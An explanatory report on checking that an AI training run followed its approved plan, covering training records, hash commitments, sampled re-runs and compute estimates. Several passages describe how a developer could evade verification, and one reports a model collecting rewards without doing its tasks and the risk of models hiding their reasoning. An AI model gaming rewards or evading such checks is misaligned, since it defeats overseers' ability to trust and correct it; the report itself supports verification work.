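# Checking that a completed AI training run matched its approved plan

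## What a training run leaves behind and what "matching the plan" means

Verifying a training run means checking, after an AI model has been trained, that the developer trained it the way it said it would. In domestic oversight, the developer is a known company that writes down beforehand what data, how much computation and which methods it plans to use. Once a reviewer (the person or body with the power to accept or refuse) accepts this description, it becomes the approved plan. Months later, a verifier, who may be the reviewer or an outside auditor, compares the run with the plan. Any difference is a deviation, whether it was made by mistake, openly or secretly.

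The verifier cannot determine whether a training run matched its plan by inspecting the finished model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges the techniques for interpreting them inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to an outside party. The verifier must therefore rely mostly on evidence left behind by the training. As of December 2026, developers' descriptions of their training rest mostly on their own word, which the Board does not accept as a replacement for outside oversight. The leading proposals for regulation deal more with testing models and setting conditions for their release than with checking afterward how developers trained them.

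### The stages of training and their traces

Large language models are mostly trained in the same stages and in the same order, and one public record covers nearly all of those stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were released with their data, code, checkpoints and logs as well as their weights. The larger model has 32 billion weights and was trained on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which is far below frontier scale, but frontier runs leave much the same types of trace.

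The team first gathers web pages, scientific PDFs and computer code, removes duplicates, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and decides how much of each source to include in the training mix. For Olmo 3, a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens became a mix of about 6 trillion. A mix can repeat some documents and leave others out, so a verifier who has only the pool does not know what data the model was trained on. This stage leaves behind source files, filtering code, mixing proportions and the final token files.

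Pretraining uses most of the computation. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token in a passage. The training code measures how wrong the prediction was (the loss), and an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 8 million tokens per step and 5.5 trillion in total, which makes well over 600,000 steps. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The open models that Ettinger and colleagues used to calibrate their tests took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

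A training run leaves many records. The loss, plotted at each step, forms a curve that falls steeply and then slowly. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs when each job started, stopped or failed. A configuration file sets the learning rate, which governs the size of each update to the weights, and the random seeds, the starting numbers for every operation that involves chance. Checkpoints are the most useful records for a verifier. Each is a saved copy of the weights, and usually of the optimizer's internal state, at one moment in training. Developers save them to recover from crashes, so they exist even if nobody plans to inspect them. Checkpoints, data order, code, settings and seeds together make up a training transcript, the full record somebody would need to repeat the run.

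Shorter phases on more carefully selected data follow. Olmo 3's "midtraining" used 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The larger model then trained on another 100 billion tokens to extend its context window, the length of text it can handle at once, from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence: 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 100 billion of mid-training, then two steps that extend the window from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. But the term "mid-training" is used for phases that differ in length and content, so a plan that gives only the term specifies very little. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the Ling 2.0 family, whose mid-training used 150 billion tokens and then another 600 billion, and included extending the context window.

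These phases also don't always form a single sequence. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team did two midtraining runs in parallel, on 512 chips each, and then merged the results, which usually means averaging the weights. No sequence of training steps leads from either parent model to the merged one, so a verifier needs both parents and the script that combined them.

Everything after this is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or sequences of actions (rollouts), and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Example answers and preference pairs usually exist as files before training on them starts. The model produces rollouts during the run, so a plan can list only the tasks, the scoring code and the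 settings. Finding out later what the model learned from requires the stored rollouts and their scores, if the developer kept them.

Bills are the crudest trace of a training run. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of 56 days of work at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. This covers all 1,024 chips for the full 56 days, although pretraining used only half of them for the first nine and a half days. Such a bill sets an upper limit on the amount of computation but gives almost no information about what was computed.

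### Why real runs stray from the plan

Crashes are routine. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, set aside about an hour of a ninety-minute lecture for keeping a run going, covering failures, checkpointing and automatic restarts. At the stated speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the Olmo 3 cluster could have processed roughly 6.9 trillion tokens in the time that pretraining took, but it processed 5.5 trillion. Even in this run, where nobody had anything to hide, about a fifth of the capacity was lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble.

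Problems during a run can also change the run itself. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a small model, on 384 chips for nearly a month. Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply because the storage system was evicting training data, so the team moved the data. Training still slowed occasionally because of the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the model, and the team replaced it. The new dataloader read long documents straight through, which made the loss noisy, so the engineers reshuffled the data with new seeds and relaunched the run.

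The run then went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, however, the new model was scoring worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same point, though the loss curve looked fine. The team trained a small model twice, with and without the technique that splits a model across several chips, and found that the chips sharing a model had all started from the same random seed. They fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch. A plan that specified the dataloader or the data order would have been out of date before the final run began. The job logs also show the abandoned trillion tokens, alongside the 11 trillion that went into the final model, as a large amount of computation that no later checkpoint builds on.

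Other changes are matters of judgement. Hugging Face planned in advance to add better mathematics and code data in SmolLM3's later stages. With its predecessor, SmolLM2, the team saw those skills lagging during training, built new datasets and introduced them partway through. The larger Olmo 3 model had a learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, so its final learning rate was 6.21 × 10<sup>-5</sup> instead of the planned 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Any verifier would spot this deviation, but it is almost certainly harmless.

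Post-training is planned even more loosely. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed there, so they ran each stage several times and kept what worked. For supervised fine-tuning, for instance, they tried four learning rates in parallel. After releasing the model, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. A plan written a year earlier could have covered this extension only by including a general permission to continue.

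### Three questions behind one claim

The statement "we followed the plan" combines several claims that need different evidence. The clearest way to separate them comes from work on treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start with a developer's confidential declaration of its models, data, code and chip use. The verifier then checks the declared uses of computation and, separately, checks that there were no undeclared ones. The same division works for a single company under domestic law.

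Baker and colleagues point out that a declaration can be false, or it can be honest and still describe something forbidden. Their example of the second is a developer that truthfully lists training data containing prohibited biological sequences. Checking a run against an approved plan therefore requires comparing the record both with what the chips did and with the plan. Without the second comparison, even a perfect training transcript doesn't show that the run followed the plan.

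The verifier also has to account for computation outside the declared run. A developer could document that run flawlessly while training something else, on spare chips in the same building or on chips it never mentioned. No amount of detail about the declared run rules this out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a separate tool for each task: re-running part of a declared workload to confirm that it occurred, and classifying enough of the remaining chip-hours to show that they did not belong to a large training run.

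The remaining question is whether the model now in hand came from that run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists this as a deployment check, to confirm that the model in service is one whose training somebody has already verified. If the model's file is identical to the one the run produced, comparing them confirms the match in minutes. Often the files differ because the developer has trained the model a little further or compressed it to make it cheaper to run. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, for example, differ by three weeks of reinforcement learning.

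Baker and colleagues rate a verification scheme by its weakest part, since a rational cheat will exploit that part. Their own scheme covers only large-scale computation, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They say that a rule on 90% of a model's training data would fall within its scope, but a rule on all of it might not. This limit matters for training plans because fine-tuning can use little computation and still do much to shape how the finished model behaves. Each of the four fine-tuning candidates for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9,200 chip-hours, under 1% of what pretraining took, so a method that confirms 99% of the computation can miss an entire fine-tuning run.

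### Accident, open change and concealment

How much evidence the verifier needs also depends on how the deviation happened. If it was an accident, the developer does not know that the run has deviated from the plan. A well-documented case involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish this text in training because it is concerned that doing so teaches a model to hide its real reasoning. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the scoring system had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same technical error had also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed.

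The company's own files contained the evidence that would have exposed the error. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an inspector who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. A sample of this size is much less likely to catch rarer faults. A previous error of the same type affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, concentrated near the end of training, and 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

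Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has falsified them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off safety filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so finding the affected conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts.

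An open engineering change is one that the developer knows about and admits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to collect rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It resumed from an earlier checkpoint with altered training environments (the simulated tasks and their scoring). In April it froze changes to those environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. Both look like good decisions, but three discarded days and a three-day secret side project can look much alike in a scheduler's records. To tell them apart, a verifier checking the run against an approved plan would also need the discarded checkpoints, the reason for the change, and a dated amendment, meaning a change to the plan that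 the reviewer approved before it took effect. Anthropic published its account in August, after the changes were made, so the account could not serve as that amendment.

A verifier can't rely on the developer's own records if the developer may be hiding something. A determined developer can edit its loss curves, configuration files and job logs, or make up new ones that agree with each other. So the verifier needs evidence that the developer cannot produce alone or cannot easily fake, such as a repeat of the computation on trusted machines, hardware measurements, or staff testimony. The verifier also has to show that nothing is missing, which is harder than showing that something is there. Redwood Research thinks a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the chain-of-thought error, but Baker and colleagues expect that a developer set on deception could get around the checks based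 on chips and monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. One of the unsolved problems they list is detecting code and data built to fool a partial re-run.

In practice, a verifier finds the deviation first and has to work out the intent afterwards, and the intent can change over time. If a developer discovers an accidental deviation in March and leaves it out of its sworn statement in June, the accident has become a concealment, even though the training is the same.

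## Writing the approved plan so that it can be checked

A verifier can find deviations from a plan only if the plan makes definite claims. Suppose a developer promises that "harmful biology data will be filtered", and after the run the verifier finds several thousand virology papers in the training data. The developer can answer that these papers are harmless, that the filter removed most papers of this kind, or that the promise covered only pretraining and the papers were added later. All of these answers fit the promise, so the verifier cannot show that the developer broke it.

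To test the promise, the verifier needs a quantity, a tolerance (how far the result may differ from that quantity), a record that would show the result, and a rule for what counts as a breach. A testable version could read:

> The final training files for all training stages contain no documents from the sources in list A. The attached classifier flags at most 1 in 100,000 of the other documents. The developer keeps the files, the filtering code and the classifier for two years. A higher share of flagged documents or a missing file is a breach.

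In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose similar claims, which require the share of data flagged by a public classifier to stay below a threshold. They would also have developers commit to a maximum number of FLOP and steps, and to a training regime, such as one without reinforcement learning. Rules can also be conditional. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) gives the example of a rule that if a model has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code, it must not exceed a set score on named benchmarks.

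The testable version guarantees less than the vague one seemed to, because any dangerous document the classifier misses counts as clean. The reviewer therefore has to assess the classifier before approving the plan, since the verifier will later check only what the classifier flagged.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

Even with a precise plan, a developer could swap the files after the run and show the verifier a cleaner dataset. A commitment prevents this by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A plan should name its hash function because older ones are weaker. NIST (2022), the US standards agency,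 told federal agencies to replace SHA-1 with SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or SHA-3.

Before the run, the developer hashes a file and gives the reviewer the hash. After the run, the developer hands over the file and the verifier hashes it again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed. The hash is useless if the developer loses the file, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so the plan must also say how long the developer keeps everything.

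*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines two properties that cryptographers want a commitment to have. It should be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches it, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file's contents. A hash alone does not hide a short, guessable file, because anyone could hash every plausible learning rate and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing, and reveals the number later along with the file.

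A single hash works badly for a huge dataset, since the verifier would need all of the data to check any of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a dataset of four documents, A to D, the developer hashes each document, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D. The developer then joins those two results, hashes them to get the final hash, called the root, and lodges it. To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the lodged one, without seeing A, B or D.

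The proof grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens, cut into pieces of 8,192 tokens, has about 2.4 billion pieces, but proving that one piece belongs to the dataset takes only 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a single lodged hash that combines a specification of the training procedure, the root of the dataset and the root of the starting weights. Shavit suggests that developers generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can regenerate them. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced.

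It also helps to commit to the documents and their order separately. When Hugging Face reshuffled SmolLM3's data partway through training, a single hash of the data in training order would have stopped matching, although no document had changed. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking outsourced training, registers the dataset's root separately from the seeds and the data order.

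A commitment shows that a particular file existed when the developer lodged the hash and has not changed since, but not that the developer used the file. A developer could lodge the root of a clean dataset, train on a different one, and later produce every clean document the verifier asks for, each with a valid proof. The developer could also train on extra data alongside the lodged files. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call a commitment on its own "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". A commitment also gives no assurance about data quality. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) points out that its scheme, which starts from published hashes, does not protect against someone planting malicious examples in the data.

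Showing that the run used the file requires evidence from the training itself. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after every step, and re-run some steps at random. In their tests on models of up to about 2 billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

For reinforcement learning, the commitment can cover only the tasks, the scoring code and the settings, since the rollouts do not exist yet.

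The reviewer also needs proof of when the plan was lodged. If the reviewer keeps its own dated copy of the hash, the developer cannot backdate the plan. If the only proof of the date is a digital signature, the type of signature matters. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, December 2026) infers from new US government advice that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme, so that scheme is the safer choice for a commitment that has to last for years.

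### An example plan

As an example, a plan might describe a dense model (one that uses all of its weights for every token) with 200 billion weights, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token (2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights), so pretraining takes about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fifth as much. The developer uses 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta used the same number for its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

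The tolerances below are illustrative.

| Claim | Tolerance | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model with 200 billion weights | None | Configuration file, checkpoints |
| Starting weights come from the lodged seed | None | Seed, generator code, hash of the weights |
| 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, all from the lodged dataset | From 10% fewer tokens to 2% more; no outside data | Merkle root, token files, log of the data order |
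| 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of pretraining | 10% either way, with abandoned work listed separately | Job logs, chip-hours, training speed |
| 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning | At most 10% more; no lower limit | Job logs, stored rollouts |
| 16,384 H100 chips | No other chips, except logged replacements for failed ones | Serial numbers, scheduler logs |
| No data from the exclusion list, at any stage | Nothing from listed sources; classifier flags at most 1 in 100,000 other documents | Final training files, filtering code, classifier |
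| Rewards come only from permitted sources | None | Scoring code, its inputs and its scores |

The tolerance for computation is wider than the one for extra tokens because a developer can count tokens exactly, while a verifier may have to estimate FLOP from chip-hours and speed.

The list of permitted reward sources has to specify which scoring programs the developer may use and what each one may read. If the scoring program involved in Anthropic's chain-of-thought error was approved and only its input was wrong, a list of programs alone would not have exposed the error.

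### Checking a random part of the run

Checking every step can cost as much as the training did, so a verifier usually checks a random sample. Suppose the verifier divides the example plan's pretraining into 1,000 segments of 20 billion tokens each, and the developer departed from the plan in 10 of them. If the verifier checks k of N segments, any one deviating segment escapes with probability 1 − k/N. The chance of catching at least one of m deviating segments is then about

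1 − (1 − k/N)<sup>m</sup>.

With N = 1,000 and m = 10, checking 50 segments gives about a 40% chance, and checking 300 gives about 97%. The formula is approximate because it treats the segments as independent draws, but the error here is well under one percentage point.

Small deviations are much harder to catch. If only one segment deviates, checking 300 finds it just 30% of the time, even though that segment contains 20 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that checking a deviating segment always reveals the deviation. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks catch at least one of the ten deviating segments about 80% of the time.

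Checking a sample takes less compute when the segments are shorter. If the verifier cuts the same run into 10,000 segments, the same deviation covers 100 of them, and checking 50 still gives about a 39% chance of catching it. Those 50 segments contain a tenth as much training, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints.

None of these figures hold if the developer can predict the sample. A developer that knows before training which segments will be checked can follow the plan in those and deviate in the others. If it finds out after training but before lodging its records, it only has to forge records for those segments. So the developer must lodge its records before the segments are chosen.

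The developer can rig the choice of segments if a public formula picks them based only on the hash of its records. It could change something trivial, such as a blank line in a log, and get a new draw. A sample of 50 misses all ten deviating segments about 60% of the time, so the developer would usually need only one or two attempts. Even against a sample of 300, it would need about 35 attempts on average. Su and colleagues prevent this by mixing in public randomness that becomes available only after the developer has posted its records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor sign the records as final before anyone opens the random seed. Shavit adds that verifiers can keep some of their tests secret, so that a developer must commit to its records without knowing how they will be examined.

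### How wide the tolerances should be

If tolerances are too tight, normal engineering decisions count as deviations. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped about 7% short of its token schedule, so a 5% limit would have flagged a harmless decision. SmolLM3's abandoned run added about 9% to its token count, which is why the example plan lists abandoned work separately. A reviewer who receives many reports of harmless deviations may overlook a serious one, and developers may stop reporting small changes. An amendment procedure helps only if the reviewer can answer quickly enough for a run already under way.

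*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that runs the training itself, then hashes and signs the data, settings and results. To keep those records trustworthy, the platform doesn't let developers run their own scripts and supports only a few simple types of task. Such strict control would not work for a team that needs to replace its dataloader within days.

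Loose tolerances can hide large changes. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, EU guidelines accept estimates of training computation that are accurate to within 30%, and developers must record how they made them. For the example plan, 30% of pretraining is 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than the whole budget for reinforcement learning. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, under the same guidelines, the threshold at which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider is a third of the original model's training computation. If a plan used that threshold for its own changes, the developer could double the reinforcement learning without crossing it. Both figures are too loose for checking a run against its plan, though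 they may suit the Commission's purposes.

For some claims, the tolerance can be based on measurements. When a verifier re-runs a segment on different chips, small rounding differences make the resulting weights slightly different, so their hashes do not match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) avoids this by logging how the developer's hardware rounded its numbers, so that an auditor can reproduce the weights exactly. Su and colleagues instead set numerical limits on the differences. They repeated honest training on ten types of chip, measured how far the gradients (the calculated directions for adjusting the weights) differed, and tripled the largest differences.

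Before Su and colleagues tripled the limits, up to 0.433% of honest steps failed the check. If failures are independent, 300 checks at that rate would produce at least one false alarm in a completely honest run about 73% of the time. Even the tripled limits rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments when they were calibrated on one dataset and used on another. Many honest developers would therefore be punished if the plan treated any failed check as a breach. It is better for a first failure to trigger a second check on different chips, with limits calibrated for the data used in the run.

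## Working out how much computation the run used

The example plan allows 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of pretraining. Data centres have no meter that counts FLOP, so the verifier has to estimate the total, using two different sets of records. The verifier can estimate how much computation the declared training needed from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and how much the chips probably did from the number of chips and the time they ran. The two estimates should roughly agree if the developer's account is complete. If the second is far higher, the chips either ran less efficiently than the verifier assumed or also did other work.

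### Estimating from the model

The usual formula for a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

The example plan's budget comes from this formula, which researchers still use. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a range of recent open models. The formula suits a verifier because they can count the weights in a checkpoint and get the number of tokens from the log of the data order, though it needs corrections for some models.

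The largest correction is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should include only the weights each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so a verifier who entered the full number would overestimate its computation by a factor of about 18.

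Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the passage, adds computation that the formula leaves out. It adds about 12 × layers × passage length × width FLOP per token, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 2.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token to the 2.43 × 10<sup>12</sup> from the basic formula, or 8%. At 131,072 tokens, the longest passages used to train this model, attention takes more computation than everything else combined.

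Even experts count attention differently. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for the same model give a figure 9% above the basic formula at 8,192 tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives one only 0.7% above it at 4,096 tokens. Halving the passage length should halve the excess, to about 4%, so the two figures must follow different conventions. One common difference is whether to count comparisons with later tokens, which the software may compute but the model never uses.

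Recomputation is a different problem, because the chips do extra work that adds nothing to the model. Training normally stores the intermediate results of each prediction until the weights are adjusted. To save memory, developers often discard these results and calculate them again. Repeating the whole prediction step adds 2 FLOP per weight per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8, so the chips do a third more arithmetic for the same training. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula that uses 8.

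### Estimating from the chips

The hardware formula is

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the share of it that the training run achieves. Chips never reach the maximum because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

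Utilisation is the method's weak point, partly because the word has two meanings. Hardware utilisation includes the arithmetic used to recompute results, while model utilisation includes only the arithmetic that the training needs. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with 57.8% hardware utilisation but only 46.2% model utilisation. A verifier who mistook the hardware figure for the model figure would overestimate the run's computation by a quarter.

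A bad guess can cause a much larger error. The European Commission (2025) accepts both formulas in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. One of the eight unnamed models it uses as examples has 1 billion weights and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The hardware estimate alone doesn't reveal a problem, but by the model formula, such a small model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much computation, three times as many as any model listed in *UberWeb*. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or many of the hours were spent on something other than putting text through the small model.

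### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, for anyone to make both estimates. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the training data as 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This estimate matches the budget in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family, rounds the data to about 15 trillion tokens, and using that rounded figure lowers the estimate by 4%.

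The same card lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, the type Meta used, so at full speed the chips could have done 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. Meta measured 41% utilisation in its main configuration with 16,384 chips. At that rate, the hardware estimate is 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 19% more than the model estimate.

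Two corrections explain most of the gap. Meta measured utilisation while training was running, but the job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta reports useful training time only as "higher than 90%". If it was exactly 90%, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Adding Nvidia's 9% for attention raises the model estimate to about the same number. Recomputation explains little of the gap, since Meta avoided it for passages of 8,192 tokens.

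The close match is partly luck. Utilisation ranged from 38% to 43% across Meta's configurations, and useful time could have been anywhere above 90%, so the hardware estimate could be anywhere from 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The final 800 billion or so tokens came in longer passages, which take more computation per token. Meta also doesn't divide the hours by stage, so some may have been spent on fine-tuning. A verifier with only these public figures could not rule out an extra 10% of computation.

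### DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the GPU hours by stage: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context window and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. They have slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, the model formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, give a figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token, which makes the total 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

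The hardware estimate depends on which peak speed the verifier uses. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process at up to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

| | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining hours at full speed | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Estimate at 40% utilisation | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
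| Utilisation implied by the model formula | 35% | 17% |

A utilisation figure is of little use without the numerical precision it applies to. The typical figure of 40% is for 16-bit training, so a verifier who combined it with the 8-bit peak would wrongly conclude that more than half of the computation was missing from DeepSeek's account. Neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is exactly right for DeepSeek-V3, because some parts of the training used numbers more precise than 8-bit.

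A dishonest developer could exploit this by declaring 16-bit training and secretly switching to 8-bit, which could provide up to twice the computation from the same chip-hours. The example plan should therefore state the precision, and the verifier should confirm it from the configuration file and a short test of the training code.

The records of Olmo 3, a more recent model from 2025, are detailed enough to show what causes the gap. Pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its stated training speed works out to 38% utilisation at the 16-bit peak. Multiplying that speed by all the chip-hours gives 1.32 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a quarter too much, because the chip-hours include time the team lost to interruptions. An honest run can easily leave a gap of this size, so the verifier needs a log of lost time before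 treating the gap as suspicious.

### What the counting rules include

The two estimates can agree and still mislead the reviewer if the plan does not define which computation counts. Three organisations have published rules for counting it. The European Commission's rules are for developers who must find out whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its recommendations in an *Issue Brief*. Epoch AI's method is for outsiders working from public information.

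All three count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Commission and the Forum both leave out recomputation. The Forum allows developers to multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed, which assumes full utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B this would give nearly three times the true figure, so the method is useful only as an upper limit.

The error margins differ widely. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, while the Commission's margin is 30%. Epoch AI gives its best-supported estimates a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, and uses factors of 10 and 31 for weaker ones. Its margins are wide because it often has to guess the utilisation, the precision or even the number of chips. A verifier with access to the developer's records should get a much more accurate figure.

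The Commission's rule on when attention can be ignored could mislead a verifier. The guidelines allow the basic model formula for "large" models, on the grounds that attention is then negligible, and define a large model as one with many more weights than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more weights than that. A verifier following the rule could therefore use the basic formula even where attention more than doubles the computation.

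### Disputed items

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more computation for other methods, and the rules treat those methods inconsistently.

In counting training computation, the Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches, and the Commission leaves out experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". The DeepSeek-V3 figures also exclude earlier research and tests. These exclusions are reasonable for judging how capable a model might be, but the excluded work still used the chips. A verifier should therefore keep two totals, one for the training that led to the final weights and another for everything the chips did. The computation for SmolLM3's abandoned trillion tokens would count only toward the second.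 If the verifier kept only the first, a developer could hide a project by calling it a failed experiment.

Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, can take a surprising amount of computation. The Commission counts this computation, including what was spent on samples the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose the developer in the example plan wanted 1 trillion synthetic tokens, so it generated 10 trillion with another model of 200 billion weights and kept the best tenth. Generation takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, so this would take 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a sixth of the pretraining budget. If the developer published the data, it would no longer have to count any of this under the Commission's rules. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data.

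In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, often a stronger one. The Commission does not require developers to count the computation that trained this "teacher". For example, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from one of its R1 models to DeepSeek-V3 during post-training, which took only 5,000 chip-hours in all, less than 0.2% of the total. That figure excludes the computation that gave the R1 model those skills. Adding distillation like this would barely change a run's FLOP count, so a plan that limits FLOP should also name any teacher models.

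The Commission's guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but they count the computation used to generate data that isn't public, and most rollouts seem to fit that description. However, this applies only when a developer is working out whether its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. For other models, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. The example plan allows 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning. If this limit covers only the updates, the developer can train on 4 trillion tokens of rollouts and use another 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate them. If it also covers generating the rollouts, the developer can train on only 3 trillion tokens.

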